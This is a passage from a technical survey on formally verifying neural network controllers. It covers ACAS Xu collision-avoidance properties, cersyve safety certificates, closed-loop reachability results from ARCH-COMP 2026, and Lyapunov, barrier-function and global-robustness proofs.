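Tools that perform well on images may not be the best choice for controllers. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark that became cersyve and verified its safety certificates with plain mixed-integer programming. They argue that most advanced verifiers are designed for robust image classification and do even worse than this basic method on small control networks. For this they cite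 the 2021 paper on β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN. They also consider their problem harder in some respects than image robustness, despite the smaller networks, because the property must hold over the entire input space.

Newer results suggest that the claim does not hold in general. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each settled all 12 cersyve queries, with an average time limit of about a minute and a half. Yang and colleagues had reported that verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours on an ordinary computer. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the networks and hardware may differ.

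The contest did not test plain mixed-integer programming, because no entrant relied on it alone. The method may still have contributed to the winning results, because α,β-CROWN uses it on smaller networks after tightening the limits on hidden neurons, and Vibecheck includes a mixed-integer solver. The results do show that good limits are not enough without a search. SuperSimple uses the same kind of linear relaxation as α,β-CROWN but never splits, and it proved none of the cersyve properties.

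Li and colleagues argue that mixed-integer methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs. A test by Zhou and colleagues, which replaced their own bound-tightening step with the commercial optimisation program Gurobi, gives an idea of the difference in speed. With Gurobi stopped after ten iterations, each round took 2.47 seconds instead of 0.0028, at similar accuracy. Gurobi was solving linear problems without whole-number variables, so the test does not show which approach is faster on a complete query. On a tiny network that needs only a few hundred cases, a slower but more precise step could still make the whole query faster.

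Yang and colleagues also made the networks easier to verify. They found that the amount of computation mixed-integer programming requires depends strongly on how many linear pieces a network has, so during training they penalised differences between the neurons' on-off patterns at neighbouring states. Fewer neurons then switch between on and off across the region, and the solver has fewer cases to examine.

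## Properties over an operating region

A verifier can often cover a wide region when a network has only a few inputs, but someone must first decide which region matters and what the network should do there. The most familiar example is the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes to convert sensor readings into advisories. Because certified aircraft hardware might not have been able to hold the table, researchers trained neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 megabytes.

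Each network has five inputs, for which Katz and colleagues give these ranges:

- distance to the intruder, from 0 to 60,760 feet
- direction of the intruder, from −π to π radians, where 0 is dead ahead and positive angles are to the left
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, from −π to π radians
- own speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second
- the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second

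Two more quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers reduced the time to nine values, so there are 45 networks. Each one scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

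### Ten properties with physical ranges

Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out unnecessary turns, inconsistent advice within a region that should have a single advisory, and strong turns when vertical separation is large. The table gives three of their ten properties and how long their verifier, Reluplex, took on each in 2017.

| Property | Input region | Required output | Time in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
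| 1 | distance at least 55,947.691 ft, own speed at least 1,145 ft/s, intruder's speed at most 60 ft/s | the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 110 hours for 41 networks; 4 unfinished |
| 5 | distance 250 to 400 ft, direction 0.2 to 0.4, heading within 0.005 of −π, own speed 100 to 400 ft/s, intruder's speed at most 400 ft/s | "strong right" | 5.4 hours for 1 network |
| 6 | distance 12,000 to 62,000 ft, direction at least 0.7 to either side, heading within 0.005 of −π, any speeds | "clear of conflict" | 50 hours for 1 network |

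In the 2026 contest, each query had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools settled all 186 queries. Property 6 used to take 50 hours and now takes less than two minutes, a speedup of at least 1,500 times. The queries that Reluplex finished took about ten days in total, while the time limits for the larger contest set add up to just under six hours. Some of the gain probably comes from GPUs, which the contest tools can use.

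Writing these properties required insider knowledge of the system. Two of the five people who developed Reluplex, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on compressing the table into networks. The team could compare a network's outputs with the table and with maps of the correct advisory for each intruder position.

Property 2 turned out to be wrong. It uses the same region as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The contest still includes property 2, so at least 35 of the 47 counterexamples that its tools report on ACAS Xu are inputs on which the network behaves acceptably. The verifier's answer is correct in each case,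 but only someone who knows the system can tell that the specification is wrong.

The odd figure of 55,947.691 feet also deserves a closer look. The networks do not receive distances in feet. According to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, users have to subtract 19,791.091 from the distance and divide by 60,261 before running the contest version. On that scale the limit is exactly 0.6:

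(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6

On the network's own scale, the two speed limits in property 1 are 0.45 and −0.45. Someone apparently chose these round numbers first and converted them to physical units afterwards, so a limit given in physical units may not have a physical reason behind it.

### How much of the range the properties cover

For ACAS Xu, unlike for photographs, the share of the input space that a proof covers is a meaningful figure. Property 1 allows any direction and heading, but only 8 percent of the distances and 5 percent of each speed range, so it covers

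0.079 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0002

or 0.02 percent of the operating range. Property 3, the head-on encounter from the first section, covers about one part in 40 million. Property 4 fixes the intruder's heading at a single value and so has no volume at all.

For 40 of the 45 networks, the contest checks only properties 1 to 4, which leaves 99.98 percent of the range without any requirement. Property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, is the only one that covers a whole range, and it applies to one network. A network could therefore pass every test in the benchmark and still give bad advice across almost all of the range. The 99.98 percent is not a probability, because some encounters are more likely than others.

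### Aircraft parts and database records

The Collins RUL benchmark, which concerns the remaining life of aircraft parts, contains both local properties and rules about whole input ranges. A script generates the local properties from recorded sensor readings.

The "if-then" properties have a different form:

if a₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ b₁, …, aₙ ≤ xₙ ≤ bₙ, then c ≤ f(x) ≤ d

Here the x values are sensor readings and f(x) is the predicted life. Choosing c and d requires knowing how long a part with such readings normally lasts. That knowledge came from industry. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, thank Eric DeWind and David F. Larsen for feedback on the estimator and its properties, and for data on how mechanical bearings wear out. Ladner and colleagues add that the complexity of the if-then properties varies with the width of their input ranges. A wide range is more useful to an engineer, but it requires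 wider limits on predicted life because the same rule then covers parts in very different condition.

A learned database index needs much less outside knowledge. The network receives a search key and predicts where the database has stored the matching record, and the database then looks near that position. If the prediction can be off by at most 20 places, the search can stop after 20 places in either direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the keys from 1,000 to 1,010 lie at positions 500 to 504. A specification could then require

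for every key from 1,000 to 1,010, the prediction lies between 484 and 520

since any number from 484 to 520 is within 20 places of all five positions. The database already contains the right answers, so a program can write one such rule for each stretch of keys. The α,β-CROWN team supplied these properties, which are part of the NN4Sys benchmark, together with Shuyi Lin and Cheng Tan of Northeastern University. A proof of all the rules for one index would come close to the whole requirement on its network, because finding the record is the network's entire job.

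### From safe advice to safe flight

An ACAS Xu network gives one piece of advice at a time, but the system must keep two aircraft apart for minutes. Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, so a turn in the wrong direction would satisfy it. Whether a turn prevents a collision depends on how the aircraft moves and on what the networks advise over the next few seconds. An "open-loop" check covers only the network, while a "closed-loop" check also includes the aircraft's motion.

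Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof for the 45 networks over the full operating range. They made the system's task easy by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning that the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

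Their method works backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all the collision states into small cells.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep the ones where a network really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain, until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system first switches on.

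If no states remain for any cell, the rounded system is safe. If a path leads back to the start, the last step is to simulate the same encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

Cells 500 feet wide, speed steps of 100 feet per second and angle steps of 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 cases. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also happened without rounding. In one encounter, a slow aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it when the system ordered a turn that brought it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −π to π. Both values mean straight behind, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. None of the ten properties compares the two ends.

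Simulation would have missed the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the same number as in the earlier certification work. Each batch produced about 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but an average of only 0.07 when they began at different altitudes. In 150 million simulations with different starting altitudes, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

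Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe under narrower conditions. For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. With speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, it took about a minute. These proofs do not apply to the original networks, whose inputs are not rounded. Bak and Tran suggest building the rounding into the real system, which would then behave like a large lookup table. This works only with few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of grid points.

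These results show that a system can be unsafe even when its network meets its properties. They are weaker evidence about the effects of compression, because the experiments tested the networks but not the table they replaced, so some of the collisions may come from the original design. In one collision, the system's range seems to have been too short. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within 60,760 feet, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. Such systems are usually judged by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them over many simulations. This standard is more lenient than a proof, because a system can score well and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

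### Following a set of states through time

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards. They need an initial set of states, the controller network, and the plant equations, which describe how the physical system moves:

ẋ = f(x, u)

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the controller's output. In each control period, the verifier bounds the network's possible outputs for the current set of states. It then computes a set containing every state the plant could reach under those outputs, and starts the next period from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state before the time limit, the system is safe until then.

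The enclosures can grow even when the real states converge. For example, if each step adds u to x and the controller outputs u = −0.5x, every step halves x, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A verifier that keeps only intervals adds the range of x, −1 to 1, to the range of u, −0.5 to 0.5, and gets −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps its interval runs from about −58 to 58. As with the absolute-value network, the error arises because the verifier combines values that never occur together, but here each step also inherits the error of the one before. Better tools keep u as a formula in x, so most of the error cancels.

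Sheikhi and Bak (2023) note that earlier closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu did not cover the system's full uncertainty and often fixed the speeds of both aircraft. They propose a series of benchmarks that starts with a little uncertainty and builds up to the complete problem.

### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for verifying systems that evolve over time, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes that category's 2026 edition, which had four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. The organisers do not rank the tools. The table shows five tasks for the three tools that were run on most of the benchmarks.

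| Task and time span | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training, 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training, 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

In the cruise control task, the car in front brakes suddenly, and the car behind must keep a distance of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its speed. The controller acts every tenth of a second, and the proof covers 50 of its decisions. The tool immrax also proved this property, in 0.12 seconds, but it assumes that the controller reacts continuously. That assumption can change the result. On a pendulum task, immrax found a violation where the other three tools proved the property.

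The quadrotor must rise to a given height and stay there, starting from anywhere within 0.4 of zero in six of its twelve state variables. CROWN-Reach cut this initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved the property only when the range was reduced from 0.4 to 0.004, which makes the set 10¹² times smaller.

No tool has solved the docking task, in which a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the limit's non-linear form. The small initial margin also seems to make the task difficult. At one corner of the initial set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a small over-approximation exceeds the limit. JuliaReach succeeded on a version of the task with half the range of starting velocities.

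The navigation results show that training for robustness can make a controller easier to verify. When one of the controllers was trained on sets of states instead of single points, CORA's verification time fell from 412 seconds to 2.3. But robustness alone does not make a controller safe. In a double-pendulum task, the tools refuted the specification for the controller labelled "more robust", while two of them proved the specification for the "less robust" one. The two specifications differed, so this is not a direct comparison.

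For a vertical collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu, the safety result depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond. In the test, an aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below, and the pilot can choose among several accelerations that comply with each advisory. If the pilot always chooses the middle one, the system is safe for the ten seconds tested at descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, but not at 25.5 or 28.5. If the pilot always makes the worst choice, it is safe only at 19.5.

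Several of the initial sets are very small. The unicycle task, a simple model of a car, starts within a square 0.05 wide, with headings from 2.1 to 2.11 and speeds from 1.5 to 1.51. Like a local robustness query, this starts from a small box around one chosen point, although the proof covers ten seconds of motion. The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand neurons. A ten-second proof does not show that the system stays safe afterwards. Proving safety for unlimited time requires a set of safe states that the system never leaves.

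### What aviation regulators ask for

Existing aviation software standards assume that developers start from written requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that these standards are insufficient for AI because AI developers start from data instead. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore preparing separate guidance. Developers have to define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the AI component must work as intended, and show that they have covered it completely, with no critical gaps.

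This is much closer to a proof over an operating region than to a certified accuracy score. The ACAS Xu benchmark would fall far short, since it covers only 0.02 percent of the range for most networks. However, EASA does not prescribe the tools or processes that developers must use, so complete coverage need not mean a formal proof for every input. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues take a stricter view in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, writing that aircraft cannot use such networks unless the networks can be exhaustively verified as safe.

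In a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined what formal methods could contribute. They used a network that predicts the remaining life of mechanical bearings, for use by maintenance crews on the ground. EASA concludes in its summary that formal methods can help to show robustness, along with stability and intended behaviour, all of which bear on its certification objectives. It adds that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

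ForMuLA's results feed into another EASA research project, MLEAP, which began in May 2022 and covers a wider range of uses. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists three uses: transcribing air traffic control speech, inspecting aircraft from images, and avoiding drone collisions with ACAS Xu. Only ACAS Xu has few enough inputs for current verifiers to cover a whole operating region.

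## Proving that a whole set of states is safe

Closed-loop proofs like those in ARCH-COMP cover the system's behaviour only up to a time limit. Proving that the system never leaves a safe set shows that it stays safe indefinitely.

### Safe now and safe for ever

Consider a car approaching a wall. Its state consists of its position p and its speed v, and the safety constraint is p ≤ 1. In each time step the car first moves by v, and the controller can then cut the speed by at most 0.5:

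- p⁺ = p + v
- v⁺ ≥ v − 0.5

The state (0.9, 0.5) satisfies the constraint, but one step later the car is at 1.4, whatever the controller does. From (0.5, 0.5), full braking takes the car to (1, 0), where it stays, exactly at the limit.

A car with a speed of at most 1 can stop within two steps. It travels v in the first step and ReLU(v − 0.5) in the second, so it can avoid the wall for ever exactly when

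p + v + ReLU(v − 0.5) ≤ 1.

Every state with p and v between 0 and 1 satisfies the constraint, but only about 44 percent of them meet this condition. The car will hit the wall if it starts in any of the others.

### From one step to all steps

Let h(x) ≤ 0 stand for the constraint on a state x, and let f(x) be the next state under a given controller. A safety certificate is a function V, and its safe set contains every state with V(x) ≤ 0. The certificate is valid if two conditions hold for every state x:

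- constraint satisfaction: if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0
- forward invariance: if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0

Forward invariance and constraint satisfaction together guarantee, by induction, that a system starting in the safe set stays safe at all times. Forward invariance keeps each next state in the set, and constraint satisfaction means that no state in the set breaks the constraint. Checking these conditions requires looking only one step ahead, so the verifier does not have to follow the system through time, and its errors do not build up from step to step.

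For the car, a valid certificate is

V(p, v) = p + v + ReLU(v − 0.5) − 1.

The first condition holds because v and the ReLU are never negative. The second holds because one step of full braking takes the car to position p + v with speed ReLU(v − 0.5), and this speed equals the distance the car still has to travel. V therefore has the same value before and after the step, so the car cannot leave the set.

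This V is also the largest value that h = p − 1 will reach if the car keeps braking. Control engineers call this a Hamilton-Jacobi value function. Most systems have no formula for it, and the traditional method computes it on a grid whose number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network can learn an approximation from random states, but its errors may let unsafe states into the set. Yang and colleagues, who created the cersyve benchmark, consider it almost impossible to prove that a network equals the true value function. They instead prove the two conditions, which are enough for safety.

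### One network for certificate, controller and motion

A standard verifier expects one network and a box of inputs. To check forward invariance, Yang and colleagues build a network that takes a state x and has two outputs:

y₁ = V(x), y₂ = V(f(x))

The function f contains both the controller and the equations of motion. A counterexample is a state with y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ > 0, so the system is in the set now and outside it one step later. A similar network with outputs V(x) and h(x) checks constraint satisfaction.

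The combined network is larger than the certificate V because it contains V twice. In cersyve, the certificate and the network that approximates non-linear motion each have two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so the combined network has about 190 hidden neurons.

Suppose an engineer forgets the second braking step and proposes p + v − 1 as the car's certificate. Its value at (0.2, 0.8) is 0, so it accepts that state as safe. The car then moves to (1, 0.3), where the value is 0.3, and passes the limit one step later. For p and v between 0 and 1, one in eight of the states that this certificate accepts is a counterexample of this kind.

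The mixed-integer solver that Yang and colleagues use cannot handle the strict condition y₂ > 0, so they search for y₂ ≥ 0 instead. This change can cause a correct certificate to be rejected, though it never lets an incorrect one pass. The car's correct certificate, for example, would fail because V stays at 0 when the car starts on the edge of the set.

### Why one bad state is enough

Suppose a system passes through 1,000 states in a fixed order and leaves the set after the last. Of these states, 999 (99.9 percent) meet both conditions. Yet the system leaves the set from every starting point, because every path goes through the last state, the only one that fails.

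For image classifiers, a certified accuracy of 66 percent is useful because a failure on one photograph does not affect the next. In a controlled system, each state determines the next, and the system may move towards exactly the states that fail. At ten steps a second, even a failure that occurs once in 10,000 steps occurs about every 17 minutes.

Sampling can still support a weaker claim. If an engineer simulates many complete journeys from randomly chosen starts, the share that stay safe estimates how often other journeys of the same kind and length will stay safe. The estimate does not cover longer journeys or starts chosen to cause a failure.

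### How cersyve produces valid certificates

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier ones checked only the surroundings of data points or limited regions, whereas a certificate must satisfy "certain properties everywhere in the state space". The nine tasks include balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a car in its lane, hovering a drone, and moving a robot arm in front of a wall. Training has three stages:

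1. Pre-training fits the network to the equation for the value function on random states. The resulting safe set is often invalid. In the simplest task, it was larger than the true one.
2. Adversarial training searches for counterexamples in batches of 1,000 and retrains the network on those it finds.
3. Verification-guided training begins when the search finds no more. The mixed-integer solver either completes the proof or returns a counterexample, which sends the network back to the second stage.

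The robot arm needed 15 calls to the solver. On the first 14, counterexamples remained that the search had failed to find.

Counterexamples become very sparse as the number of state variables grows, and they lie near the edge of the safe set, since a single step rarely takes the system out of the set from deep inside it. An ordinary gradient search heads straight for the edge and gets stuck there. The team's search turns as it nears the edge and continues along it. On the cart-pole task, the team's search cut retraining time from 4,590 seconds to 83. On the robot arm, training with the ordinary search reached the limit of 100,000 iterations without success, while training with the team's search succeeded after 25,200.

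Retraining also tends to shrink the safe set. If the system leaves the set from a state x, training can fix this by lowering V(f(x)) or by raising V(x) until x is no longer in the set. In the extreme case the set becomes empty, and it then passes verification because no state satisfies V(x) ≤ 0.

To counter this, the team looks for states just outside the set that satisfy the constraint and enter the set in one step. Adding such a state to a valid safe set keeps it valid. If the car's safe set contained only (1, 0), for example, the state (0.5, 0.5) could be added, because full braking takes the car from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0).

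The third problem is computing time. Without the training penalty on differing on-off patterns described earlier, two tasks with four state variables exceeded the two-hour limit. The table shows how this penalty affects the time for the final proof, and how adding entering states affects the size of the safe set. To measure size, the team simulated 100 steps from random states and counted how many of the safe starting states the certificate included.

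| Task | State variables | Proof time, no penalty | Proof time, with penalty | Safe states included, no enlargement | Safe states included, with enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 89.7% | 94.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 30.0 s | 3.9 s | 85.6% | 96.2% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 2,597.5 s | 11.6 s | 67.1% | 91.1% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 202.4 s | 1.4 s | 65.1% | 75.0% |
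| Quadrotor | 4 | over 2 hours | 2.9 s | 87.2% | 90.6% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | over 2 hours | 171.5 s | 1.4% | 40.4% |
| Point mass | 4 | 1,216.6 s | 48.2 s | 18.0% | 59.4% |
| Robot dog | 5 | over 2 hours | 311.9 s | 65.9% | 87.2% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 178.3 s | 5.5 s | 0.0% | 40.3% |

The two-hour limit applied to retraining, including failed proof attempts. Even with the penalty, retraining took longer than the final proof on every task except the cart-pole. The longest retraining time was 854 seconds, for the robot arm.

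The number of state variables does not predict the proof time well. The robot arm has the most variables, but its equations of motion are linear, and the proof took 5.5 seconds. The cart-pole has only four, but a network has to approximate its non-linear motion, which adds neurons and linear pieces.

The team also tried a penalty that two of its members had helped design for certified robustness training. It reduced proof time on four tasks but increased it on others, from 202 to 1,541 seconds for lane keeping. A training method that helps with small balls around individual inputs does not necessarily help when the property must hold across a whole set of states.

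An earlier team had trained a value network without verifying it and used it as a safety filter on a real robot dog. Such a filter checks whether the next action would keep the robot in the safe set and, if not, switches to a backup controller. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that the unverified network classified as safe but from which the robot later came too close to an obstacle. Their verified network excludes that state from its safe set. With a valid certificate, the filter keeps the system safe whatever action the main controller proposes, as long as the system starts in the safe set and moves as the model predicts.

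The contest report by Ladner and colleagues describes the benchmark as having two networks for each task, one pre-trained and one retrained, but the contest used only 12 networks. The best tools reported six counterexamples and six proofs, as one would expect if six tasks each supplied one invalid and one valid certificate.

### Stability and Lyapunov functions

A system in a safe set may wander around in it for ever. If a drone is supposed to hover at one point, engineers also want stability, meaning that it returns to its target from every state in some region. They prove this with a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls by at least a fixed fraction κ in every step:

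V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x)

With κ = 0.1, V is below 1 percent of its starting value after 44 steps. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system reaches the target. Verifiers prove convergence for part of this region, usually the states in a chosen box B where V(x) is below some threshold ρ.

A falling V is not quite enough, because the next state might lie outside B, where nobody has checked anything. Earlier methods proved that V falls throughout B and then kept only the largest region V(x) < ρ that stayed clear of the box's edges. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, a different team from the creators of cersyve, put everything into one query. For every x in B, one of these must hold:

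- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the region
- V falls by the required fraction, and the next state is in B

V now has to fall only inside the region being certified, and that region can extend to the edges of the box. The paper's example is a system with two state variables in which every step multiplies the state by 0.9. With V as the squared distance from the target and a box from −1 to 1 in each direction, the older method certifies a disc, while the new one certifies the whole square, which is 27 percent larger. With six variables, the new region would have about 12 times the volume of the old one, because a ball fills little of a high-dimensional box.

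The states closest to the target are especially hard to verify because V and the required decrease both approach zero there, so even slightly loose bounds can make the proof fail. The team therefore changed α,β-CROWN to favour splits at the target. They also proved stability for controllers that cannot measure the whole state. A second network estimates the state, and the query includes the estimation errors as extra variables, doubling the number of state variables.

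Both Yang teams trained their networks on individual counterexamples. This removes known failures but does little to tighten the verifier's bounds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted certified training to whole regions. Its method, CT-BaB, uses a loss much like the one used to train the image classifiers in the contest, with one term for the proved upper limit on the violation and one for the worst violation an attack finds.

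A single bound over the whole box would be far too loose, so CT-BaB divides the box into cells. After each pass through the training data, it halves every cell it cannot yet verify, choosing the direction that gives the lowest loss. The cells never overlap and always cover the whole box. When training ends, the verifier can start from these cells instead of finding the difficult areas again.

On a drone that moves in a vertical plane, Shi and colleagues compared their results with those of the 2024 stability paper. When the controller could measure the full state, verification took 49 seconds instead of 1.1 hours, and the proved region had 16 times the volume. When the controller could measure only part of the state, verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region had 164 times the volume. With six state variables, a region with 16 times the volume is only about 1.6 times as wide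 in each direction.

The contest benchmark LSNC-ReLU comes from this work. Its proposers trained the controller and the Lyapunov function with CT-BaB and replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so that tools do not need to handle sines and cosines. A proof for one of the benchmark's ring-shaped regions is only part of a stability proof, because the drone's next state may lie in a lower ring that needs its own proof. A ring that starts above V = 0 also leaves out the difficult states nearest the target.

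### Barrier functions

A control barrier function certifies safety without requiring the system to approach a target. In continuous time, and with V ≤ 0 marking the safe set as before, a simple version of the condition is

dV/dt ≤ −a · V

for some positive a. Well inside the set, where V is strongly negative, V may rise quickly. The permitted speed shrinks to zero at the edge, so the system can approach the edge but not cross it. The word "control" means that at every state at least one available action must satisfy the inequality. Engineers can then use the function to filter the actions of any controller.

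In continuous time, a system can leave the set only through its edge, so counterexamples to invariance lie on the edge. A system that moves in steps can jump out from the interior, as the car does from (0.2, 0.8) when the certificate admits too many states, so the verifier has to check the interior as well.

The cersyve paper describes two ways in which others have verified barrier functions represented by neural networks. One splits the ReLU network into its linear pieces and solves a separate optimisation problem on each. This required extending a classical theorem on invariance, because the edge of a ReLU network's safe set has corners. The other uses branch and bound to find the parts of the state space where the barrier condition is still unproved, and adds training data from those parts. According to the paper, most methods of this kind had worked only with fewer than four state variables,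 or on special systems with up to eight.

### Proving how far a learned value function is from the true one

A valid certificate proves that the states in its set are safe, but it doesn't show how many other safe states it leaves out. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) bounds the safe set from both inside and outside. Its method works in continuous time up to a fixed end time T. It models safety as a game between a controller that steers the system away from an unsafe set and a disturbance, such as wind, that pushes the system towards it. The true value function V* is positive at states from which the controller can keep the system out of the unsafe set until T, whatever the disturbance.

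V* solves a differential equation, and a network V_θ learns to solve it approximately. The solver dReal, which can handle functions such as sines and exponentials, then proves two limits over the whole domain:

- at the end time, V_θ differs from the correct value by less than ε₁
- at every time, V_θ misses the differential equation by less than ε₂

From these, Solanki and colleagues derive a limit on the error of the value function itself:

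|V_θ(t, x) − V*(t, x)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ · (T − t)

Suppose ε₁ is 0.01, ε₂ is 0.02 and one second remains, so the limit is 0.03. The controller can certainly avoid the unsafe set from states where V_θ is above 0.03, and certainly cannot under the worst-case disturbance from states where V_θ is below −0.03. The states in between remain undecided. The limit grows with the time remaining, reaching 0.21 at ten seconds, so this method cannot give a useful guarantee for unlimited time.

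A single state with a large error matters here too, because ε₂ must cover the largest error anywhere. The team therefore trains on the largest error in each batch as well as the average, and adds samples around every counterexample that dReal returns. The paper's worked example has only two state variables. For general non-linear problems of this kind, no algorithm can guarantee an answer in every case.

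### When the model is wrong

All these proofs hold only for the equations of motion in the query. If the car's brakes reduce its speed by only 0.4 per step, the car goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.1) and then to position 1.1. It hits the wall, even though the proof is still correct for brakes that reduce speed by 0.5.

Six of the nine tasks in cersyve have non-linear motion, and a network learns to approximate that motion from simulated data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a mismatch with real robots. They treat their proofs as applying to the approximate system, which is adequate for a benchmark, and write that real-world use will require verification to account for the approximation error.

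The 2024 stability paper avoids this error by verifying the drone's non-linear equations directly, although those equations may also describe a real drone inaccurately. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) proved stability for a neural network that approximates the drone's dynamics, then ran 10,000 simulations with the original equations. Their controller and a standard linear one both succeeded in 8,078 of them, and the linear controller never succeeded where theirs failed. These results are encouraging evidence about the approximation but don't prove that it is accurate enough.

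A more rigorous solution is to include the uncertainty in the query. For the car, brake strength could become a third input, ranging from 0.4 to 0.5, and the certificate would have to hold for every value in that range. At a speed of 0.5, a car with the weakest brakes needs a distance of 0.6 to stop, so the safe set no longer includes (0.5, 0.5) but still includes (0.4, 0.5). The disturbance in CARe serves the same purpose. Each extra unknown adds a dimension to the problem and usually shrinks the safe set.

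### Few dimensions and small sets

Six state variables are enough for a simple model of a drone or a robot arm, but a controller that takes camera images as input has thousands of inputs. LinearizeNN, the contest's aircraft taxiing benchmark, avoids this by adding a generative network that produces the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and passes it to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two for variations in the surroundings. A proof about this network covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may differ from those a real camera records.

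Recent progress, such as the 2026 contest results on LSNC-ReLU and the drone proofs with Clip-and-Verify, has mostly been in speed and in the number of tools that can do such proofs. The number of dimensions is still low.

A serious objection to these proofs is that they can succeed on a set too small to be useful in practice. Yang and colleagues criticise two earlier stability proofs for systems with six state variables, including the one by Dai and colleagues, because the proved regions were small and training took hours. Yang and colleagues' own cart-pole certificate leaves out about 60 percent of the safe states, so a safety filter based on it would often override harmless actions. But small sets are not inevitable, since the same method included 96 percent of the safe states for the pendulum and 87 percent for the robot dog.

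Training only for a valid certificate can still produce a region with almost no states in it. Shi and colleagues note that a network could meet their stability condition this way by making V large almost everywhere, so they add a loss term that rewards a larger region. Anyone who relies on such a proof therefore needs to know how large the verified set is, as well as whether verification succeeded. The cersyve team estimates the size by simulation, while the two-sided bounds in CARe can prove how much a set leaves out, at least up to a fixed time.

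## Properties that compare pairs of inputs across the whole domain

A cruise controller that receives nearly the same readings twice should respond in nearly the same way. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* uses this example to motivate global robustness. The requirement mentions no data point and no correct answer, only pairs of inputs. Over a domain D, an output f of a network is (ε, δ)-globally robust when

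for all x and x′ in D: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Here ε is how close two inputs must be for the rule to apply, and δ is the largest output change the rule allows. The absolute-value network satisfies the rule with δ = ε on any interval, because moving x by 0.1 changes |x| by at most 0.1.

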